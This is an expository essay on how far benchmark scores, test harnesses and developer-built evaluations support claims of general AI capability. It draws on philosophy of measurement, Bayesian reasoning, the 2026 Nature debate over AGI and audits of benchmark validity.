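# Inferring general AI capability from demonstrated performance and developer-chosen tests

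## What a test score is and what is inferred from it

When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said of artificial general intelligence (AGI), "I do think we're there". *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) starts its account of the public evidence for his view with a test score. AGI has no agreed definition, but people who claim it usually mean that a system has general capability, which is the ability to reliably do many different kinds of task, including kinds on which nobody has tested it. That last part is hard to show with a test, because any test consists of particular tasks that somebody chose.

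Most of these tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. Each question or task in a benchmark is called an item. Early AI researchers promised machine translation and object recognition within a few years or even months, and DARPA, the US defence research agency that funded much of the work, found it hard to tell whether they were making progress. In the late 1980s the agency therefore switched to concrete problems, with public training data and scoring on data the contestants hadn't seen (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025). In 2012 a neural network beat its rivals by a wide margin on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, and Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) dates the deep-learning revolution from that win. Freiesleben and Zezulka's *The Benchmarking Epistemology*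 points out the irony that DARPA adopted benchmarks to get away from grand claims about general intelligence, and researchers now cite benchmarks to support them.

### Building a benchmark

There is no standard method for designing automated benchmark evaluations. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a request for comments from the US standards institute, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". Designers still tend to go through the same steps, and a choice at any step can change the score.

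Someone first has to name the ability that a test is meant to measure. HeadTopics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark* describes how OpenAI recently built a benchmark of "everyday tasks". OpenAI started with national surveys of how people spend their time, excluded activities such as sleeping and eating, and asked around 4,000 people what they wished an assistant would help with. About 100 ChatGPT users then wrote the tasks and the rubrics for marking them. Astra's 80% is therefore a score on tasks that some ChatGPT users thought of asking for, which may not represent everyday life.

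ImageNet's curators took pictures from web searches, had at least ten paid online workers label each one, and threw out those on which the workers disagreed. This makes the labels trustworthy, but it also removes ambiguous pictures, which may well be the hard ones. For the competition, the organisers drew 1,000 categories from more than 5,000, then added 90 dog breeds to make it harder.

The scoring rule can matter as much as the items. ImageNet's organisers let a system make five guesses per picture and counted it right if one of them matched the label. A system that answers "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" for a picture of a miniature schnauzer gets full marks. A system that answers with two other kinds of schnauzer, a terrier, a mailbox and a street sign gets no marks, even if the picture shows the dog in a street. Newer benchmarks, which test systems on long computer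 tasks, also have a scoring problem. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) reports that nobody has assessed whether the graders of several widely used ones reward the intended ability.

Designers then usually test people on the same items, because a score of 60% is hard to interpret without knowing whether people get 30% or 100%. The comparison depends on which people they choose. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* sets the bar for AGI at "most human experts", while other comparisons use the median volunteer. When designers express the score as a fraction of human performance, this choice changes the score itself. How hard people find a question is also a poor guide to how hard models find it. NIST's *New Report* (February 2026) gives estimates of how hard 22 models found each question in GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, and these estimates are only weakly related to the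 question-writers' difficulty ratings.

Publishing test items lets outsiders check them for errors, but published items also end up in training data, which researchers call contamination. A held-out set, kept from the public and from developers, guards against this. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST started a programme in July 2026 to test models on such data. Even hidden items become somewhat less informative with repeated use, because a developer who repeatedly sees the scores and keeps whatever raised them is fitting the system to the test without reading the questions.

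A model can only take a test through a harness, the software that sets its prompts, tools, memory and limits. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, scored Astra at 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

Finally, an index averages the scores from several tests. The often-quoted Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines nine tests of knowledge work, coding, science and general questions. The page that explains it, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, lists 14 others as legacy tests. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index at 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The model got that score at its highest effort setting. One setting lower, it ties with its rivals at 62, according to the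 blogger thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

An average can also stay the same while scores on individual items change. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, imagines 100 items, half of which gain 0.20 while the other half lose 0.20, leaving the mean unchanged. Reynolds also cites a similar pattern in a real data set, where irrelevant text was added to benchmark items. Across 32 pairings of model and benchmark, the median net change in score was under one percentage point, while the median figure for how far individual items moved, up or down, was nearly seven.

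### The chain of claims

The path from such a number to a statement about general capability runs through several separate claims:

1. The system got this score on these items with this harness. This assumes little more than correct marking.
2. It would get about the same score on further items of the same kind. This adds that the items are a fair sample, that there are enough of them, and that the model hadn't met them before.
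3. It has a named capability, such as legal reasoning. This adds that the items cover what the name covers, and that the scoring rule rewards that ability and not some other way of getting the answer.
4. It is generally capable. This adds that its success extends to kinds of task that nobody sampled.
5. It will be useful in practice. This adds that the product, its users and their work resemble what the evaluators tested, or that the differences don't matter.

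How well a test score supports a claim about a named capability depends heavily on the claim's wording. Freiesleben and Zezulka reviewed the evidence on ImageNet and concluded that its error rates are a poor guide to error rates on other collections of images, but that the ranking of models mostly carries over. ImageNet results therefore support "this model classifies images better than that one" much better than they support "this model gets 4% of images wrong".

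Inferring general capability raises a different problem, which Reynolds traces to the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far fits the hypothesis that emeralds are green. It fits equally well the hypothesis that emeralds are "grue", meaning green if examined before some future date and blue if examined after it. Likewise, a system that passes tests in law, mathematics and coding may be generally capable, or it may only be good at short, self-contained problems that resemble its training material. Adding a fourth subject in the same format doesn't help distinguish these explanations. An evaluator has to change the conditions that might explain the system's success, for example by using long tasks or unfamiliar material.

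A conclusion drawn from several findings can be wrong even if each finding is sound. Reynolds gives an example. Suppose a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when the test supplies the relevant texts, and lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in memos from a product that looks up its own sources. Both findings may be sound, yet the product may overlook a controlling case in one memo out of five, because the test didn't require searching and the lawyers checked only the citations in front of them. Some vendors have made this sort of inference. They advertised legal research tools as free of hallucination, meaning invented or unsupported answers, because the tools drew on authoritative databases. Magesh and colleagues later measured hallucination on more than 17% of queries for two of these tools.

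Even studies that do meet in the middle can fail to combine. Let B be a system's benchmark score, D the defects in its draft, and Z the defects left after a lawyer's review. Then

P(Z | B) = Σ P(Z | D = d, B) × P(D = d | B), summed over the possible values d.

One study may estimate P(D | B), how defects in drafts vary with the benchmark score, and another may estimate P(Z | D), how well reviewers catch defects. But the equation requires P(Z | D, B), which equals P(Z | D) only if the score gives no further information about the review once we know the draft's defects. It may well give some. If high-scoring systems make more fluent mistakes, reviewers will trust them more, and the combined prediction will be too optimistic for the systems with the highest scores.

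A firm can skip most of this inference by testing the finished product on a sample of its own work. If the product does well, the firm has good evidence that it suits that work, but almost none about its general capability. Likewise, failing to establish general capability doesn't show that a product is useless.

### What sampling error covers

Estimating a system's expected score on similar items from one test score is a standard problem in statistics. If the system gets a proportion p of n items right, and the items are independent random draws from a larger pool, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a score of 50% on 50 items, the standard error is √(0.25/50), or about 7 percentage points, so the usual 95% interval runs from roughly 36% to 64%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items. Ten questions about a single passage also provide less information than ten independent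 ones.

The formula breaks down near a perfect score, since at p = 1 it gives an error of zero. The better method is to find the highest true failure rate q at which a perfect score is still plausible. A system passes 43 items in a row with probability (1 − q)^43, which falls to 5% when q is 6.7%. A perfect score on 43 items is therefore still consistent with a failure rate of about 7% on items drawn the same way. Near a perfect score, one more failure can change the conclusion. In a hypothetical example from Reynolds, a law firm tolerates defects in up to 3% of memos and checks 200. One bad memo puts the 95% upper bound on the defect rate at 2.35%, which is within the firm's limit, but two put it at 3.11%, which leaves the question open.

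NIST distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of items from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The simple formula for uncertainty suits the wider population but overstates the uncertainty about the fixed set. Two models can therefore differ clearly on a benchmark without enough evidence to conclude that they differ on similar questions in general. Running a model several times on each item reduces uncertainty by averaging out the model's inconsistency, but it adds no new items.

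This arithmetic does not apply to items drawn even slightly differently. ImageNet has roughly 100 evaluation images for each of its 1,000 categories, which puts the standard error below 0.2 points. When Recht and colleagues built a new version of the set in 2019, following the original procedure as closely as they could, models did about 11% to 14% worse on it. They attributed the drop mainly to subtle differences in how the two sets of images were assembled.

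### False credit and false denial

Someone reading a test score may credit a system with an ability it lacks (false credit) or deny it an ability it has (false denial). A learner driver who has practised only the examiner's usual route, for example, may get false credit by passing the test and then make mistakes at the first unfamiliar junction. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, illustrates false denial with a dog that takes a written intelligence test. The dog scores zero, at least in part because it can't read or write, although dogs clearly have some intelligence.

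Burden distinguishes performance, which is what a system did on particular tasks under particular conditions, from the capability behind it. For example, a score of 80% on a set of mazes is performance and would change with the mix of easy and hard mazes, whereas reliably solving mazes up to a certain size is a capability and doesn't depend on the mix. People often credit systems with capabilities they lack, or deny them capabilities they have, because they treat a statement about performance as a statement about capability.

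Guarding against one of the two errors can make the other more likely. An evaluator who fears false credit will choose strange items and allow few tools, and may end up with something like the dog's exam. One who fears false denial will put more effort into elicitation (getting the system to show its best performance) and may supply part of the ability through the harness. Burden is concerned with safety, where both errors can do harm. People may trust a system that isn't fit for the job, or feel sure that it lacks some dangerous trait because a poor test failed to bring it out.

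### Skill and intelligence

People argued about whether skill at a task shows intelligence long before there were benchmarks. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing opened a paper with the question "Can machines think?" but soon replaced it with the question of whether a machine could converse so well that an interrogator couldn't tell it from a person. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had objected a year earlier that writing a sonnet would count only if the machine wrote it from thoughts and emotions it felt, not by shuffling symbols. Turing answered that by this standard nobody could be sure that other people have minds either. Most commentators take his test as a practical shortcut. *Beyond Behavior* (Konigsberg, 2026) argues that it reflects a deeper commitment to treating behaviour alone as evidence, and that benchmark designers inherited this commitment without much discussion.

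In 2019 François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, raised a different objection. He accepted testing behaviour but argued that existing benchmarks measured skill at particular tasks, which a developer can produce with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He proposed defining intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it starts with and how much practice it gets. His paper introduced ARC, a set of puzzles that was the predecessor of ARC-AGI-3.

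*GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, lists his definition alongside OpenAI's (economic value), DeepMind's (a profile of cognitive abilities) and Anthropic's (the acceleration of research), and says test results seem to contradict one another because there is no common standard. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) explains disagreements between experts in a similar way. The researchers who saw an early AGI in GPT-4 were looking at the breadth of its performance, whereas Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who has rated AI systems below a house cat, was looking at planning and reasoning.

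LeCun made this point again in November 2026, after Elon Musk had hailed a mathematical proof produced with Anthropic's Claude as superintelligence. LeCun wrote that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours of practice, while full self-driving remains out of reach despite billions of hours of training data. His comparison applies Chollet's argument to an everyday skill. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes one reader's reply that the 17-year-old had already had 17 years of training. Anyone measuring efficiency in Chollet's sense has to decide how to count those years.

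## Philosophical arguments about inferring competence from performance

Burden's distinction between performance and capability has an older version in linguistics. In 1965 Noam Chomsky separated competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, what the speaker manages to say and understand on a particular occasion. English grammar allows the sentence "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died", in which a dog chased a cat, the cat bit a rat, and the rat died. Most English speakers can't follow it at first hearing. They have no trouble with "The rat the cat bit died", so they know how to put one clause inside another. The usual explanation is that they run out of working memory when they have to do it twice, so a linguist who treated every error as a gap in the speaker's knowledge would get the grammar wrong.

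In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to comparisons between people and machines. Image classifiers could by then match human accuracy on ordinary photographs, but they also gave confident labels to images that people saw as meaningless static. Firestone pointed out that such errors could reflect differences in test conditions rather than the lack of some human ability, since people can describe an image however they like, but a classifier must pick from a fixed list of labels. When experimenters gave people a choice of labels and asked them to guess the classifier's answer, people often guessed right. Firestone called for "species-fair" comparisons, which put similar constraints on both sides. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, researchers still disagree about whether people and models should take identical tests or tests adapted to how each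 of them works.

Psychologists apply the distinction between competence and performance to both successes and failures. A student who cheats can pass a test without knowing the material, and a very anxious student may fail despite knowing it. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) say in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* that AI researchers use the distinction almost entirely to discount successes. They call the habit of treating every failure as incompetence "auxiliary oversight", because it overlooks auxiliary factors, which are causes of failure unrelated to the ability being tested.

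One of their examples comes from Hu and Frank, who asked language models whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" was better English. They also measured the probability the models assigned to each sentence, and the models often did better by this measure. The question tested two separate abilities, following grammar and commenting on it. Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat language models on nested sentences like the one about the rat, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on deeper nesting.

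Failures can also come from too little computation. Geiping and colleagues built a model that can refine its internal state many times before it answers. They gave it a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and had to buy larger jars because something was "too big". Given the same sentence, the same model favoured "jars" as the missing word after a few rounds and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more.

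An evaluator could excuse any failure by blaming it on an auxiliary demand of the test. Millière and Rathkopf therefore require that the demand actually lowers performance and is conceptually separate from the ability being tested. People can disagree about the second condition. Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat the average person on analogies between strings of letters. Lewis and Mitchell found that the models did worse when the alphabet was shuffled, and concluded that the models had no general competence at analogy. Webb's group replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which models do badly without a tool. Even if experiments establish that models count badly, they can't establish whether finding one's way around an unfamiliar alphabet is part of analogical reasoning or an auxiliary demand.

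Millière and Rathkopf also describe mechanistic chauvinism, a bias in judging successes that leads people to dismiss a model's competence because it doesn't solve the problem the way people do. They argue that a model that has learned a general method for addition can add, however odd the method. A model that had only stored a huge table of sums could not, because it would fail on any sum missing from the table.

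### A machine that looks up its answers

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a harder case, a table in which programmers have written down every sensible typed conversation that fits into an hour. The number of conversations is finite because people can type only so fast. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds the stored conversations that open with that remark, picks one, and types its next line. After the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three lines, and it continues this way until the hour is up. The machine converses as sensibly as its programmers would, but Block thought it had about as much intelligence as a toaster because it only searches a list.

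He argued against the view that being intelligent is simply being able to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. If his machine is possible in principle and isn't intelligent, that view is false. Two systems could then behave identically although only one of them was intelligent, and the difference would lie in how they produced their answers. Behaviour therefore doesn't logically entail intelligence. One could reply that the machine would be intelligent, but few people find that attractive once they have seen how it works.

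The natural objection is that nobody could build Block's machine. Even if the judge makes only 20 remarks and has 10,000 sensible options each time, the table needs 10,000^20, or 10^80, different endings, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Block accepted that the machine was impractical but said, rightly, that this didn't matter because he was asking what intelligence is. But as the computer scientist Stuart Shieber argued in 2007, someone asking what a good conversation is evidence of can ignore machines too large to exist. Any machine that physically exists and can keep up such a conversation must be doing something cleverer than looking up whole conversations.

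Whether a high score rules out stored answers depends on how many different questions the test could ask. A table with 500 rows is enough to answer a fixed benchmark of 500 questions, and a model whose training data included the questions may have stored the answers. A system could also easily store the sums of all 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, but there are about 8 × 10^19 pairs of ten-digit numbers, so a system that reliably adds those must have some method for adding.

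Ruling out the complete table leaves many possibilities between a table and general competence. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, mentions "approximate retrieval", Subbarao Kambhampati's term for working out an answer from similar questions and answers in the training data. Approximate retrieval takes far less storage than a table and can succeed on questions the model has never seen. An hour of good conversation is therefore strong evidence that a system generalises, but weaker evidence of how far it generalises.

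### Succeeding when it tries

Philosophers have also asked what it means to say that a model can do something. A natural answer is that the model does it reliably under some conditions. This excludes a single lucky success and allows for failures due to a bad prompt. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, think that most practitioners assume something like this, but argue that it counts some coincidental successes as capabilities. In their example, a man called Kevin correctly sorts a collection of vases into Ming originals and forgeries. He can't detect forgeries if he has only memorised the labels from seeing these vases before, or if he is only picking out the most worn vases, which happen to be the forgeries.

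Harding and Sharadin borrow an idea that philosophers have applied to people for over a century: someone can do a thing if they would succeed were they to try. On their definition, a model can do X if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X whenever the best explanation of its output is that the output was directed at X. The background conditions include the prompt and the rest of the harness. The clause about explanation replaces "trying", so the definition doesn't assume that models have intentions.

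An evaluator can check whether an output was directed at X by changing the input. The output should change if the difference matters to X and stay the same otherwise. Suppose a model gets the prompt "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" and answers 57, which is correct. If we replace 23 with 24, a system that was adding would answer 58, but this one will still answer 57. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst tried changes that shouldn't matter to arithmetic when he tested Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to add by tapping its hoof. As Mitchell recounts, Pfungst found in 1907 that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, or when Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans was watching for small changes in the questioner's expression and stopped tapping when he saw them.

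The definition also clarifies some confusing cases. A model behind a perfect content filter keeps its general ability to write harmful text but lacks that ability as deployed. If Kevin worked for an auctioneer who showed him only vases he had memorised, he would have an ability specific to that job without having the general one. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* cites the basic definition as a philosophical account of what evaluators mean by a capability, so the definition has some use outside philosophy.

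The behavioural check has several weaknesses, some of which Harding and Sharadin acknowledge. For some abilities, there may be no irrelevant changes to make. In translation, for example, almost any change to a sentence changes the correct translation. The check also can't distinguish between two abilities that always produce the same outputs. Block's machine would pass it, since its reply depends on what the judge asks and stays sensible when the judge rephrases. Harding and Sharadin say that evaluators may then have to look inside the model.

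Another problem with Harding and Sharadin's procedure for measuring a capability is that it discards outputs that fail the check for trying. If a model guesses on the 60 hardest of 100 problems and gets 38 of the other 40 right, discarding the guesses as non-attempts gives a success rate of 95%. But if the model guesses because those problems are beyond it, 38% is closer to the truth, not counting any lucky guesses. Harding and Sharadin warn against claiming an ability when a model tries on only a narrow range of questions, but they set no threshold.

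The phrase "some set of background conditions" is also permissive, because a helpful enough harness can do part of the task. Harding and Sharadin count as the model only the core function that maps input text to scores for the next piece of text. They treat everything else as a background condition until the harness becomes so complex that it makes more sense to speak of a new model, and they draw no sharp line between the two cases. The lack of a sharp line matters a great deal for a system such as Astra, whose score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on the harness.

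Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, that anyone who treats a score as evidence of capability already assumes a theory of what it means to be capable at the task. In tests, they found that reported performance can depend strongly on the evaluator's modelling assumptions. They propose an "Evaluation Card" on which evaluators would record and justify those assumptions.

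### Rival descriptions and broken chains

Even if a model is clearly trying and succeeding, we still have to decide what it is succeeding at. This is Goodman's problem about green and grue emeralds, which Reynolds applies to a model with a high score on legal questions. The model may be good at general legal reasoning, at answering legal questions when someone supplies the relevant text, or at recognising patterns in questions from familiar sources. All three descriptions fit every item on the test, but they lead to different predictions about how the model would handle a request to find the current law, compare the sources, and write a memo with citations.

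Goodman's own solution was to project terms that have a good record in past predictions. People have long used "green" successfully, and nobody has ever relied on "grue". This solution is hard to apply to AI. "General legal reasoning" has a decent record as a description of people who pass law exams, but models may differ from people in exactly the respect at issue. Other philosophers put more weight on causes and background theory. Reynolds doesn't choose between these approaches, but asks evaluators to state which unobserved cases they are extending a result to and on what assumptions.

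Reynolds also has a formula for the trouble with the legal memos, where two sound findings didn't support the conclusion drawn from them:

Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁).

Here Warr means "is justified", C₂ ∘ C₁ means making inference C₁ and then inference C₂ from its conclusion, and the crossed-out arrow means "does not imply". In the simplest failures, the two inferences use the same name for different things, so the conclusion of the first is not the premise the second needs. Reynolds would have evaluators compare five features wherever one inference builds on another: the system, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome, and the period. A base model answering self-contained questions in March and a product drafting memos in October may differ on all five, even if people call both "the model doing legal work".

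Even when the steps of an inference connect, the combined prediction can still be far off. Suppose that a weak system and a strong system draft memos for the same requests, and the same lawyers review them. The weak system makes 180 errors, mostly invented citations, and the lawyers catch 170. The strong system makes 20, mostly missing cases that nothing in the draft points to, and the lawyers catch 10. Overall, they catch 180 of 200 errors, or 90%. Someone who applies that rate to the strong system will expect 2 errors to remain, but 10 do. The error count and the overall catch rate are both correct, but the prediction is wrong because the lawyers catch a smaller share of the strong system's errors.

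Reynolds argues that the saying "a chain is only as strong as its weakest link" doesn't make this point obvious, because the saying assumes there is a chain. With AI evidence, that assumption needs checking, since different organisations often produce the evidence in separate studies. This is especially important for general capability. The term "general reasoning" doesn't specify a population of cases, conditions or a measured outcome, so it can't by itself connect a benchmark to a workplace. Somebody has to measure how scores relate to results there, and the inference then rests on that measured relation rather than on the idea of general reasoning.

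### How much a pass should change our minds

The arguments so far establish that a success has several possible explanations, but not how much any one success should count. Probability theory can help with that, and two recent proposals apply it to AI evaluation. One is a framework by Millière and the cognitive scientist Jennifer Hu, described in an abstract in the seminar announcement *MQ Philosophy WIP* (Hughes, 2026). The other is *A Bayesian epistemology for LLM evaluation*, a talk at ICML 2026.

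The central idea is that a result supports an ability only to the extent that we would expect the result more from a system with the ability than from one without it. The ratio between these two expectations is the Bayes factor, and it updates our beliefs as follows:

odds of skill after a pass = odds of skill before × P(pass | skill) / P(pass | no skill).

The numbers in this example are made up. A model takes a test, and before seeing the result we think it equally likely that the model has the skill or is merely familiar with questions like these. A skilled model would pass 95% of the time. A familiar but unskilled one would pass a public test 90% of the time, but a new test only 20% of the time. After a pass on the public test, the odds are 0.95 to 0.90, so our belief that the model has the skill rises from 50% to 51%. After a pass on the new test, the odds are 0.95 to 0.20, so it rises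 from 50% to 83%.

| Test | Pass rate if skilled | Pass rate if only familiar | Belief in skill after a pass | Belief in skill after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public test | 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% |
| New test | 95% | 20% | 83% | 6% |
| New test, clumsy harness | 50% | 20% | 71% | 38% |

The bottom row adds an auxiliary factor of the kind Millière and Rathkopf describe. If a clumsy harness makes even a skilled model fail half the time, a failure should lower our belief to 38%. An evaluator who doesn't notice the problem will lower it to 6%, which is false denial. A clumsy harness also makes a pass less informative, because skilled models pass less often while the familiar ones pass as often as before.

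Repeating a weak test adds little evidence. Even if ten public tests were fully independent, passing all of them would raise the probability of skill to only 63%, well below the probability after passing one new test. In practice, they wouldn't be independent, because familiarity that helps on one public test probably helps on the next.

We can also use the framework to choose the next experiment, by picking the one we expect to remove the most uncertainty. At even odds, there is one bit of uncertainty. With the numbers above, the public test removes less than 0.01 bits on average, and the new test removes about 0.48.

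These results are only as accurate as the probabilities used to calculate them. If the "new" test closely resembles old ones, a model that is merely familiar with them might pass it 60% of the time, and a pass would then raise belief in skill only to 61%. Real systems may also have part of a skill, a possibility that the two explanations leave out. People who start from different odds will reach different beliefs even if they agree on the Bayes factor. Under the original probabilities, someone who gave skill a 10% chance beforehand should give it about 35% after a pass on the new test.

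According to the abstracts, a well-designed behavioural test can rule out many explanations of a person's performance, because we know a good deal about how people solve problems and what makes them fail. We know much less about what strategies a language model may have learned or how it reacts to small changes in formatting. The same score can therefore be strong evidence about a person but weak evidence about a model. For this reason, the ICML talk gives more weight to evidence from inside the model.

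### The dispute in Nature

In February 2026 *Nature* published a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields are philosophy, computer science and linguistics. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their claim that current AI systems already have general intelligence "by reasonable standards". According to a summary by Erika Johnson of the University of California, San Diego, where three of the four work, they argue that we should judge general intelligence in machines as we do in people, by looking at increasingly demanding evidence. The lowest standard is ordinary literacy and conversation, the next is expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. They say the best language models already meet the lower two standards,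 and that we can't demand the highest because hardly any people meet it.

The argument is strongest as a challenge to consistency. We credit a colleague with general intelligence without inspecting her brain. Anyone who accepts breadth of performance as enough for her but not for a model has to name a relevant difference other than that the model isn't human. Chen and colleagues also hold that many features of human thinking are inessential to intelligence, which is close to what Millière and Rathkopf say about mechanistic chauvinism. The breadth is also some evidence of intelligence in itself, since no stored table of answers could cover it.

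*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* is a longer version of Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus's reply in *Nature* to the claim that AGI has arrived. They argue that people who make this claim mistake good approximations of intelligence for the real thing. They say that "AGI" has historically meant flexible competence that holds up in unfamiliar situations, and that success on well-known tasks doesn't demonstrate it. They give the example of pigeons that learned to tell whether a photograph had people in it. The pigeons succeeded even with photographs they had never seen, but nobody concluded that they could reason flexibly about anything else.

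Their best evidence is a comparison by Loru and colleagues (2025), who asked people and language models to rate the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The final ratings often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident ratings even when told explicitly that the matter was uncertain. Comparing only the ratings would not have revealed this difference. Their economic evidence, which includes Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, is weaker. Low returns could come from slow adoption as easily as from limited ability, and the studies they cite date from 2023 to 2025.

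Part of this dispute is about words. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes Chen and colleagues for slipping from "general intelligence" to "AGI", and Quattrociocchi and colleagues likewise accuse them of redefining AGI. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper from the same month, questions whether general intelligence is a single capacity. It defines general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goal in many environments, and predicts that AI will combine superhuman ability with errors that few people would make. On that view, a list of an AI's expert feats and a list of its silly mistakes can both be accurate without settling whether it has general intelligence.

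Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the claim of Chen and colleagues to functionalism, the theory that having a mind depends on what a system does and not what it is made of. The two sides may well disagree about functionalism, but a functionalist could accept the whole case made by Quattrociocchi and colleagues. The abilities they find missing, such as correcting errors and generalising reliably, are things a system does, and the news study measured behaviour.

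They disagree more clearly about whether broad success means about the same for a model as it does for a person. A person who can hold a conversation, win an olympiad medal and solve research problems in several fields almost certainly has general intelligence, because nobody could memorise or practise enough to do all that without it. A language model, however, has trained on a large share of what people have written. Chen and colleagues' argument depends on such a system being unlikely to succeed so broadly without general intelligence, while Quattrociocchi and colleagues think it quite likely that one could. To use made-up numbers again, suppose that we start from even odds and that a generally intelligent system would show this breadth with probability 0.95. If a system without general intelligence would show it with probability 0.05, we should be 95% confident that the model has general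 intelligence. If that probability is 0.70, we should be 58% confident. We can't learn which figure is right from more successes of the same kind, but we might from tasks on which the training data gives little help.

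## Reviews and audits of the tests

Tests often have flawed items or incorrect scoring, although the reasoning so far has assumed otherwise. Some researchers have read the papers that introduce benchmarks to see how carefully the designers worked. Others have checked individual benchmarks item by item for mistakes.

### How researchers design benchmarks

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) compares benchmarks that people treat as measures of general ability to a museum in a 1974 Sesame Street book. The museum is billed as holding everything in the whole wide world, but it has a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. One of the paper's examples is GLUE, a set of English language tasks. Its designers asked colleagues for ideas, received 30 proposals, and dropped many because of licensing trouble, awkward formats or too little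 room for improvement. The eight or nine remaining tasks all involved classifying single sentences or pairs of sentences. When a Microsoft model beat the human score on GLUE's successor in 2021, the company called it "an important milestone toward general AI".

Raji and colleagues argue that no finite dataset can stand for general ability, and that enlarging the dataset won't help. I think its finite size matters less than how its tasks are chosen. Pollsters can estimate the opinions of millions of people from a sample of a thousand because they know roughly who the millions are and can pick among them at random. Nobody has a list of the tasks that "language understanding" covers, so test designers can't sample them at random and instead take what is easy to get. Raji and colleagues call the results "samples of convenience". They accept benchmarks for concrete, well-described tasks, but for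 broader abilities they suggest other methods, such as analysing a system's errors or removing its parts one at a time. They deliberately discussed only general vision and general language ability, but their argument applies at least as well to AGI, where it is even less clear what to sample from.

Four years later, a much larger group that included Raji checked how common such problems were. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, a small language model screened out the clearly irrelevant ones, and 29 expert reviewers read the remaining 522 and kept 445. For each paper, a reviewer recorded what ability the benchmark was meant to measure, what the tasks were, how the designers scored them, and what they claimed from the scores. The reviewers were mainly looking for signs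 of construct validity, or how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure.

| Practice | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability in question | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with similar ones | 35.2% |
| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Drew at least some items at random | 17.1% |
| Used error estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
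| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Nearly half of the papers' definitions were of contested ideas such as "harmlessness", so only about two papers in five had a definition that most researchers would accept. Five papers in six gave readers no way to tell whether a difference in scores was due to chance. If two models score around 50% on 500 items, a lead of three points can easily be chance.

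Many papers also relied on convenience sampling. According to the review's results, 12.3% used only this method and another 27.0% used it for some of their items, although a later passage gives 27.0% as the total. Bean and colleagues illustrate the problem with AIME, a school mathematics exam that forbids calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to handle on paper, so a model's AIME score is a poor guide to how well it handles larger numbers, which are harder for language models.

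The review ends with eight recommendations: define the ability, test only that ability, choose representative items, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination, use statistics, analyse the errors, and justify the claim that the test is valid. Bean and colleagues apply these to GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school math word problems. They conclude that it is generally a valid test of grade-school mathematics, but that its designers should have analysed the models' errors and held some items back. They are also uneasy about interpretations that go beyond "math problems" to "logical reasoning".

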